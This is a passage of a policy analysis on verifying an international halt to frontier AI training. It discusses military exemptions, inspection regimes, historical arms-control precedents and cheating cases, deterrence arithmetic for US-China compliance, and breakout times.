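South Korea asked to start talks in September 2026 and held its first technical meeting with the IAEA on 8 October. It plans to use uranium enriched to no more than 20%, well below the 90% or more typical of weapons. InDepthNews had argued that the Australian and Brazilian programmes could encourage other countries, including South Korea and Japan, to seek the same exemption. South Korea had its own reasons, but each new case makes the exemption look more normal.

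States also disagree about who may approve an exemption. China wants the Board and all the IAEA's member states to decide how inspectors monitor South Korea's submarine fuel, while the United States says the IAEA already has authority to negotiate (VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*). Britain answered Chinese criticism of AUKUS by saying that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the finished Australian arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action" (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). This leaves unclear whether the Board could reject the arrangement.

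Paragraph 14 would be a poor model for AI chips. Inspectors can measure uranium before it goes into a reactor and again when it comes out, and missing fuel is evidence of a violation. A chip used for a year to train a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one used to answer questions. Counting the exempt chips would show that the military hadn't passed them to someone else, but not what it had done with them.

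Negotiating an exemption can also be slow. Australia has been talking to the IAEA for five years. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a task that took 10,000 chips at the start of such talks would need only about 41 at the end. States would therefore have to settle the terms of an AI exemption before signing the agreement.

### Chemical, biological and climate treaties

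The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much tighter exemption. States may keep small amounts of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, for research, medicine and protective work such as testing gas masks. Each state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It may make them in one small declared plant, with production vessels of no more than 100 litres each, and there are narrow allowances for a few other laboratories. International inspectors visit the plant and can install monitoring instruments. No state is publicly known to have used its declared plant to build up an arsenal. One tonne could still kill many people, but it is a tiny fraction of the roughly 40,000 tonnes Russia declared when it joined.

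The convention's exemption for law enforcement is vaguer, and it has caused more trouble. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia treated this as a police operation. Only in 2021 did member states decide that the exemption does not cover spraying such drugs. States don't have to declare a fixed quota of chemicals for police use, so outsiders have much less to check.

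The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets states keep germs and toxins if the types and quantities are justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty sets no numerical limits and has no inspectorate, so only a state's intent limits the exemption. States have exchanged voluntary reports since the 1980s, but many don't send them. The Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme after joining, partly disguised as civilian research. Even honest defensive work can look suspicious. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that, to study the threat, American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for growing microbes. The US government called the projects defensive, but some arms-control experts thought they broke the treaty.

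The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, exempted only some military emissions, although people often say it exempted armed forces altogether. States had to count emissions from military fuel burnt at home. They could leave out fuel for international flights and voyages, military or civilian, and fuel used in multilateral operations under the United Nations Charter. These exclusions depended on where and why armed forces burnt the fuel, and had no upper limit. Expert reviewers checked national reports, but governments could keep military figures secret by merging them with others, so it is hard to tell whether anyone abused the rules. The United States, whose armed forces used the most fuel, never ratified the protocol.

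These treaties had very different outcomes, for many reasons besides the wording of their exemptions. The one-tonne limit still looks like the most useful model for AI, because it is a fixed number set far below what a state would need for a military advantage. The biological exemption most closely resembles a rule that would let armies train whatever AI models they considered necessary for defence.

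### Quotas and separate facilities

A quota for AI would let each state keep a fixed number of chips that inspectors don't check. If the quota had to rule out any violation within a year, it could be only about 32 H100s, since that many could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year. States might accept a larger quota if they cared mainly about frontier models. A thousand H100s could do about 31 times that much computation in a year, but would need 16 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

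An army could do quite a lot with a quota of a thousand chips. The chips could produce about 85 billion tokens a day if they ran at 10% of their maximum 8-bit speed and the model performed 200 billion operations per token. That is more than 20,000 words a day for each of the 3 million people with access to the Pentagon's AI platform. AI agents use far more text than people do, so the quota might restrict their use. But the Pentagon could do its unclassified work in inspected data centres and reserve the quota for classified work.

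A quota of this kind would require someone to count the chips, perhaps by tracking them from the factory. It would also have to shrink as training methods improved. If the methods became three times as efficient each year, a thousand chips could do after two years what takes 9,000 today. And the agreement would have to forbid allies from combining their allowances, or the 32 members of NATO could pool 32,000 uninspected chips.

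Armed forces could have much larger facilities if those were suitable only for inference. These facilities could use the inference-only chips of the proposed hardwired pause, or small groups of ordinary chips connected by very slow links. Inspectors could check the equipment before the military loaded any secret data, seal it, and return periodically to examine the seals. The AUKUS plan is similar in that Australia is due to receive the reactors for the submarines it builds as complete, welded units. Armed forces already keep classified networks apart from others, so a separate building for inference would not be unusual for them.

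An army with separate facilities could still use them to produce attempts for reinforcement learning. Inspectors would therefore still have to check which model the chips were running, unless the army accepted chips with one approved model built into their circuits.

States could also make their exemptions reciprocal, so that each gets only what it grants to others. This would reassure governments that fear falling behind, but it wouldn't make the exempt training safer. If the United States and China each exempted 10,000 chips, two armies could train forbidden models instead of one. States would also have to choose between exempting equal numbers of chips, which would favour countries with fewer of them, and equal percentages, which would favour the United States.

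### Managed access to classified sites

Inspectors can enter a secret site without seeing everything in it. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this managed access, and applies it when one member state demands a challenge inspection of another:

1. The accuser names the site and explains its suspicion. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it.
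2. The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they reach the country. It may negotiate over the boundary of the area, but must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. They can watch the exits while they wait.
3. Inside, the state may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off screens. It may limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It may also let inspectors choose only a certain number of rooms, at random.
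4. If the state keeps something hidden, it has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it isn't connected with the suspected violation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt military bases from inspection. Inspections are also harder to block under the convention than under the MIRI draft, which would let either the United States or China veto one. If an AI agreement copied the convention's rule, neither country could block an inspection of its own bases without the support of many other states.

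The rest of the procedure would need big changes, because the chemical rules explicitly let a state log off its computers, which would hide what AI inspectors need to examine. An AI version might let the army cover its screens and labels but require it to let inspectors choose chips at random, check the snapshots in their memory and compare the model with the approved list. A neutral "trusted cluster" could make the comparison and report only whether the models matched.

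Timing would also be a problem. Chemicals can leave traces that a laboratory may detect weeks later, but an operator can wipe a chip in far less than 108 hours. Even the MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline would give an army time to delete the evidence. Managed access would therefore work only if tamper-proof equipment had been recording what the chips did all along. Inspectors could then use it to read those records without exposing secrets.

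There is little experience to show whether rivals would cooperate with inspections that protect military secrets. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Brazil's prototype reactor is more encouraging, because inspectors have checked a military design there while Brazil kept parts of it secret. But Brazil invited the inspectors, and nobody was accusing it of cheating.

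### Whether armed forces would agree

One objection is that no major army would accept any of these arrangements. A rival would learn from a quota how much secret computing an army has. Equipment that records what military chips do might give spies a hidden way in. A commander at war will not want to switch off a data centre because a seal is broken.

Armed forces have sometimes accepted intrusive rules when they couldn't otherwise get what they wanted. A South Korean official told the Korea JoongAng Daily that an arrangement with the IAEA was effectively a precondition for submarine fuel, because Washington would not supply the material if the talks went badly. Britain and the United States have also agreed to transfer nuclear material to Australia only after it has an arrangement in place, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna. The governments that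 control the chip supply could likewise refuse AI chips to any army that kept inspectors out.

That would put pressure on most countries, but much less on the United States, which has considerable control over the supply, or on China, which is building its own. These two would have to be persuaded by the chance to inspect each other's military data centres. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and under a site exemption neither could disprove this. If they agreed to exempt only the military use of models and to allow checks on the hardware, both could keep their present models and still know that the other was not training a better one. If both insisted on closed sites with tens of thousands of chips, the agreement would limit companies and smaller states but leave the United States and China free to compete in secret to train better models.

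## What nuclear and other arms control shows about agreement and cheating

Rival powers have tried for more than a century to limit each other's most dangerous weapons. Their experience is evidence about whether rivals will agree to limits, how long cheating stays hidden, and what happens to states caught cheating. AI chips differ from warships and plutonium in ways that can make inspection easier or harder, so each case has to be checked to see whether it applies to AI.

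### Whether rivals agree

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come before controls. States would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

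A United Nations commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to the US Department of Energy.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. Soviet archives suggest a more basic obstacle, which was that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway notes that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build one in August 1945. Stalin approved a Soviet call for international inspections in November 1946 only after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet side looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification. Gromyko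 concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

The Americans were hardly more committed. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had, and they call the failure "overdetermined". They also warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case. But they think the episode does show that a radical plan can become a great power's official policy, though support for it may be "tenuous and cynical".

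An AI halt would avoid one of the Baruch Plan's problems, because both sides could stop their large training runs on the same day. But as with the Baruch Plan, the country that was behind would have to accept staying behind, or believe that winning the race was worthless.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped dozens of warships and, with a few exceptions, stopped building battleships for ten years. The treaty set the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. It had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, so rivals would have had time to respond to cheating. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions to its negotiators and knew the lowest ratio it would accept.

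The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which paused battleship building, is probably the closest precedent for a halt among great powers, and it lasted until Japan withdrew at the end of 1936. The navies kept competing by building more cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers turned out to be well over the 10,000-ton limit, which was hard for other countries to check because they could not weigh the ships by looking at them. AI inspectors would have a similar problem with a large data centre, because they could easily see it from outside but could not tell what it was running.

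The scope of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was tied even more closely to what each side could detect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. They did not reach a compromise, and the treaty banned all tests except those underground.

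The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it allowed underground tests and did not end the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A similar compromise over AI would ban training runs only in data centres that satellites can recognise, so runs on smaller clusters would stay legal, as underground tests did. This would stop the biggest projects for a while, but the training still allowed would grow more dangerous as methods improve. Some suspected nuclear tests also remain unresolved, despite sixty years of advances in seismology. US officials allege that China secretly carried out a nuclear test in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

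### From SALT to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each side used its own satellites to count the other's launchers and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers but didn't limit warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their strategic arsenals grew rapidly, so ControlAI is too generous when it writes that the SALT treaties "did not fully succeed" in reducing arsenals. Anyone who limits chips or FLOP should expect developers to improve whatever the treaty doesn't count. A second SALT treaty followed in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

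Inspectors came later, with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty abolished a class of land-based missiles, and by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them under each other's observation. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and American officials dated the tests back to 2008. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

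The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range weapons as well, and New START replaced it in 2011. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit such agreements with the fall in the American and Russian stockpiles since the Cold War. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. The treaties contributed to the fall, but the Soviet Union also collapsed, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty.

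Mutual vulnerability made these bargains possible. Once each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, a few hundred more warheads added little, so each could accept a cap without giving up much. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI has no obvious point beyond which more capability adds little. A government that expects each improvement to bring more power will expect to give up a lot by accepting a cap, unless it believes that superintelligence would endanger its builder too.

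New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, demanding that the United States end its support for Ukraine. American officials still judged, from satellites and other intelligence, that Russia had not greatly exceeded the limits, though it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024. Inspections therefore proved less essential than many people had assumed, at least for missiles, whose silos and submarines are far easier to count from space than the operations inside a computer.

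New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but then declined it, calling instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United States and Russia had no formal limits, tacit understandings or negotiations. Kommersant reported that Washington didn't want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own.

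China has little reason to join. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits or dates, and its four points don't mention AI.

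The end of New START also shows that warheads a treaty leaves in storage can be deployed once it ends. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed arsenals if each loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry. Crews could arm bombers within days or weeks, while submarines would take many months. New START capped spare launchers to slow such a buildup, but it didn't cap spare warheads.

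The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because it leaves most AI chips intact and restricts how they can be used. Scher and colleagues accept that this shortens breakout time. They write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states scrapped the chips and the factories. They chose the weaker rule so that people could keep using existing AI.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) raises the broader objection that the leading states have never clearly agreed to hold back a powerful weapon unless they had something else that could easily take its place. The cases above fit that claim quite well. Navies that gave up new battleships still had cruisers and aircraft carriers, states that stopped testing in the air tested underground, and the INF Treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. Under an AI halt,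 the substitutes would be existing models and specialised military systems, which are useful, but nobody who expects superintelligence to decide future wars would consider them equivalent to it.

### How long cheating stayed hidden

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969 and admitted IAEA inspectors. In the early 1980s it began a programme to enrich uranium for a bomb and kept it largely hidden for about nine years. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited regularly. They had the right to check the nuclear material Iraq had declared, and in practice they did not enter buildings that held none of it.

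Inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991, after the country's defeat in the Gulf War. The Security Council gave them far wider powers, a defector told them what to look for, and in June they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. The equipment used a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, and Western analysts had paid more attention to newer methods. An AI inspector who looks only for clusters of the latest Nvidia chips could make the same mistake.

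The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension of its inspection agreements that about 140 states now apply. States that adopt it must report much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges, and inspectors can visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can find microscopic particles of enriched uranium in these samples years later. In 2003 such samples revealed enriched uranium at an Iranian workshop even though Iran had renovated it. An AI agreement could give inspectors similar access rights, but they could not use a similar sampling method because a chip leaves no residue of the model it trained.

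The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for longer. It had already set up supposedly civilian laboratories by 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention came into force without any inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The size of the programme became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

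This is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and it took 14 years for an insider to expose its scale. If only 1,000 of them understood what it was for, that is one revelation in 14,000 person-years, or a chance of about 0.007% per person each year, well below the 0.1% that was the lower of the two rates used earlier to illustrate the exposure of a secret AI project. One case can't establish a rate, and a programme in a more open country would probably leak sooner, but a closed state can evidently hide the scale of a very large programme for years.

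Syria's chemical weapons show that inspectors can find a violation without being able to clear it up. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to use force, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships took them away for destruction within a year. Inspectors began to find gaps in the declaration in 2014, and Syria amended it repeatedly over the next decade. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, killing dozens of people.

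Inspectors in Syria could take samples, hold interviews and demand answers about its chemical weapons, but they could not make the government answer honestly. They got full cooperation only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, eleven years after Syria declared its stockpile. They then estimated that there could be more than 100 sites to examine, several times as many as his government had declared. Yet Syria had given up most of its stockpile. An AI agreement might likewise bring most of a country's chips under monitoring but never account for the rest. Even a small number of unmonitored chips could matter more over time if better training methods kept increasing what they could do.

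### What happened to those who were caught

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Inspectors found in 1992 that the plutonium it had declared didn't match their samples, and a deal with the United States then froze the known programme for eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium as well. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

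Other governments therefore had more than three and a half years between an open withdrawal and a test. They held talks but did not stop the programme. The Security Council imposed its main sanctions only after the test, and North Korea has carried out five more tests since. War was an unattractive alternative because North Korean artillery was in range of Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. North Korea could also keep the reactor and the expertise it had built up as a member. To prevent this, the MIRI draft would require a departing state to hand over its chips, but a government prepared to defy the treaty could refuse.

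Iran's case is more mixed. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the IAEA later concluded that the country had concealed parts of its nuclear work for 18 years. The Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006, and American and European measures cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half between 2011 and 2013. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to make enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year.

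The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Punishing a state that complies damages an agreement at least as much as failing to punish one that cheats, because it removes the reason to comply.

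The 2015 Iran deal included a mechanism that an AI agreement could borrow. Ordinarily, a permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Under the deal, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A veto could therefore help restore sanctions, whereas Baruch and Gromyko had argued about vetoes that would block punishment. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States or China could probably block any finding against itself.

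A rule can restore sanctions, but states still have to apply them. Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions on Iran as invalid. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that both had used trade to support Iran even during the American war against it. A ban on selling AI chips would need the cooperation of only a handful of supplier governments, so it would be harder to undermine than an oil embargo, but it would have much less effect on a state that makes its own chips.

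### Fissile material and AI chips

Proposals for an AI halt often treat advanced chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium and plutonium, the fissile materials that are the hardest ingredient of a nuclear bomb to get. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Amir accepts nuclear arms control as a model for writing rules but rejects it for enforcing them. He argues that a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI draws on data, algorithms, computing power and talent from across the world economy. He adds that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor.

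That is right about models and algorithms but only partly right about computing power, since frontier training needs rare equipment in conspicuous buildings. He also understates how hard nuclear inspection was. Inspectors can examine a centrifuge hall only if they know where it is, and Iraq and Iran both hid theirs for years.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 8 kg of plutonium for one bomb, by the IAEA's reckoning | Perhaps 100,000 chips for a frontier model in 2026, and fewer each year |
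| Who can make it | More than a dozen states have enriched uranium or separated plutonium | Very few firms, all dependent on one Dutch company for the best machines |
| Who owns it | Mostly governments and closely regulated power companies | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian use | Power stations, research and medicine | Software and services throughout the economy |
| Traces of misuse | Radiation and particles that last for years | None, once someone has wiped the memory |
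| Useful life | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear materials. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but no smuggler could sell a working substitute for the chipmaker TSMC. Chips are also easier to count because they are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, so even honest operators lose track of it. In 2003 Japan announced that its plant at Tokai could not account for 206 kilograms, enough for about 25 bombs, though it later reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. Nuclear inspectors also have to detect the loss of a much smaller share of the world's stock. Eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, is about 0.0014% of the world's separated plutonium, while 10,000 chips are 0.05%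 of the world's frontier AI chips.

The largest difference in the other direction is that better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed, and no nuclear weapons treaty has had to cope with a comparable change. If the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon fell at the same rate, by two-thirds each year, 8 kilograms would shrink to 33 grams in five years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

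Ownership also matters, because governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while companies own most AI chips and earn large revenues from them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the danger of a nuclear bomb was obvious to everyone after Hiroshima, whereas AI accidents are harder to picture and more theoretical. But they also thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests. That still seems true of their knowledge, but the war in Ukraine and the contest over chips make the claim about their interests less convincing.

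### How much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

Emery-Xu and colleagues regard the NPT, combined with norms against using nuclear weapons, as the only multilateral approach to powerful military technology with a strong precedent. The treaty helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states, but so did American security guarantees, pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan, export controls and the cost of a bomb. Its supporters often cite President Kennedy's 1963 warning of a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. There are nine today, but the difference doesn't measure the treaty's effect, both because of these other factors and because Kennedy was describing a possibility he feared.

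Only North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS. The claim is accurate but narrower than it sounds. The IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. North Korea probably separated some of its plutonium after joining the treaty but before letting inspectors check its declarations.

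CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 studies that tried to isolate the treaty's effect statistically, with varied results. The effect is hard to isolate because states choose whether to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in a bomb and all sign. Of the other 20, which are tempted, half sign, and five signers and five non-signers try to build a bomb regardless of the treaty. Then 5 of the 90 members try, or about 6%, compared with 5 of the 10 non-members, or 50%. The treaty would appear to cut the risk by a factor of nine even though it had no effect.

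Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating how willing each state was to join treaties. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS doubts that any such correction can work, because nobody can observe which states would have forgone nuclear weapons without the treaty. It concludes that researchers cannot credibly isolate the treaty's effect with the data they have. The most defensible reading is that the treaty probably helped, but nobody knows by how much.

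The NPT is also a limited precedent for an AI halt because it stopped most states from acquiring a weapon that five of them were allowed to keep. It is much better evidence that the United States and China could keep other countries from training frontier models than that they would give up such training themselves. And an agreement under which one more state acquired nuclear weapons in over twenty years is a success by ordinary standards, but not for people who think a single superintelligence would be fatal.

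| Case | What happened | What made the difference | Do AI chips share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No agreement | One side had the bomb and the other was determined to get it | Partly, since the United States leads but China is close behind |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Agreement until 1936, with some cheating on size | Battleships were visible and slow to build | Chip factories and the largest data centres do, small clusters don't |
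| Partial test ban, 1963 | Agreement only on tests that instruments could detect | Detection from a distance | Only at large sites |
| SALT to New START, 1972–2026 | Agreement, then no limits | Mutual vulnerability and countable missiles | Only if leaders fear superintelligence itself, and computation is harder to count |
| Iraq | Hidden for about nine years, until a lost war and a defector | Inspectors saw only what Iraq declared | Yes, without a right to search elsewhere |
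| Soviet biological weapons | Suspected after five years, exposed by a defector after 14 | No inspections, and laboratories that looked civilian | Small clusters do, and a treaty could provide inspections |
| Syria | Gaps found within a year, full access after 11 | Inspectors could not compel honest answers | Yes, though chip sales records would help |
| North Korea | Left the treaty and kept its weapons | It kept its equipment, and war was too risky | Yes, for a state that already has enough chips |
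| Iran | Sanctions imposed, lifted and restored | No veto could stop their return | A treaty could copy the rule, and few suppliers would make a chip embargo stronger |

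## Whether the United States and China would sign, comply and punish

A halt would achieve little unless the United States and China both signed it, and each would keep to it only while cheating looked like a bad bet. Suppose one of them is considering a secret training project. Let G be what it would gain if the project succeeded, L what it would lose if others found out, and q the chance that they catch and stop the project in time. The government does better by complying if

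q × L > (1 − q) × G

Other states need a better than 50% chance of stopping the project if the gain and the loss are equal, and a better than 90% chance if the gain is nine times the loss.

The value of q depends on whether inspectors find a project in time and whether other governments then stop it. If inspectors have a 90% chance of finding it in time, and other governments then have a 60% chance of stopping it, q is 54%. Perfect inspections would raise q only to 60%. When the cheater is as strong as the United States or China, the response is probably less reliable than the inspections.

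Fear of the other side can also raise G, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating will value its own secret project partly as insurance against falling behind. Inspections that reassure each side about the other therefore reduce both the temptation to cheat and the chance of getting away with it.

### If success would destroy the winner

A government has less to gain from cheating if it thinks that a successful project might destroy it too. If d is the chance of that and D is the harm, the expected gain from success falls from G to (1 − d) × G − d × D. The table shows how high the chance of stopping a cheater must then be to deter cheating when G is nine times L.

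| Chance that success destroys the cheater | q needed if destruction is as bad as success is good | q needed if destruction is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 88% | 78% |
| 15% | 86% | 47% |
| 30% | 78% | None |
| 60% | None | None |

A government in the last row has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching. Convincing leaders of the danger can therefore do as much for compliance as better inspections. But each new leader would have to share that belief for as long as the halt lasted, and the belief would have to apply to the specific project a government was considering. If a government thought a forbidden model was safely short of superintelligence, d would be close to zero and inspections would be as necessary as before.

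Signing is a separate decision, and it depends partly on whether a country expects to win the race. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, that winning would be as much better than a halt as losing would be worse, and that destruction would be five times worse than losing. It would then prefer a lasting halt only if it put the risk of destruction above about 11%. A country that expected to lose would prefer the halt even if it saw no risk of destruction. By this reasoning, China should be easier to persuade, provided it trusts the inspections and doesn't expect to catch up. But Stalin was also behind in 1946, and he refused to stop because he meant to have his own bomb.

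President Trump's public statements suggest a high G and a low d. After meeting President Xi in November 2026, he repeated his view that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI of any kind. He has also called the technology "almost completely good" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A leader who believed both would have little reason to sign a halt, and would comply with one only under very strict inspections.

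### How long a breakout would take

A state could also break the limit openly by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it had declared. At the speeds assumed earlier, one million H100-equivalents would take about six days to perform 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as Grok 4's training run.

Real training runs take much longer, for several reasons. Few sites have close to a million chips, so most states would have to link several data centres. Each adjustment to a model depends on the one before, so adding chips helps less and less as they spend more time waiting for each other. Some chips will fail during the run, and engineers then have to go back to a saved copy of the model. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds, and a model may need hours to finish a long task before anyone can score it. Developers also have to prepare the data and test their settings on smaller models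 before the run, although a state planning a breakout could do much of that quietly beforehand.

On Fithian's estimate, GPT-6 Astra's training run would take at least 12 to 18 days on a million chips if the work could be divided perfectly among them. Delays would probably extend that to a few months. A state seeking to dominate the world would also need a model well beyond today's, which haven't given anyone that power. A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take 58 days on a million chips, and one a hundred times the size would take 19 months. Better training methods would shorten these times, and nobody knows how large a run superintelligence would need.

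Other governments would notice the expulsion of inspectors immediately. They would then have weeks or months to agree on what it meant and respond. The mechanism that restored United Nations sanctions on Iran took 30 days, and sanctions would not shut down the computers. A response that works within weeks has to act on the chips or their power supply, so the parties would have to arrange it beforehand.

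### Whether to watch the chips or destroy them

States could lengthen breakout time by destroying chips instead of monitoring them, but the United States and China would start with very different numbers of chips. By the estimates given earlier, the United States has about 15 million frontier AI chips, or 75% of the world's total, and China has 1.12 million, or 5–6%. If each country could use all its chips together, a training run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's would take the United States 39 days and China 17 months, so China would have far less warning of an American breakout than the United States would have of a Chinese one.

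If both countries destroyed the same percentage of their chips, both would need longer to break out, but the American advantage would remain. If the United States instead cut its stock to match China's, it would have to give up more than 90% of its chips, along with most of the services that run on them. An American president seems unlikely to agree to that.

Destroying chips also makes hidden ones more valuable. While a rival has a million chips in declared data centres, 10,000 secret ones are a small advantage, because the rival could resume training and soon overtake the cheater. If the rival has scrapped its chips, the same 10,000 might be the largest cluster left. So states that aren't confident of finding hidden chips have a reason to keep their own, even though keeping them shortens breakout time. If states instead replaced their chips gradually with inference-only ones, as in the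 hardwired pause, the declared stock would become less useful for a breakout each year. The advantage of a hidden stock would still grow, but more slowly than if the declared chips were destroyed, so inspectors would have time to look for it.

### What the two governments have agreed

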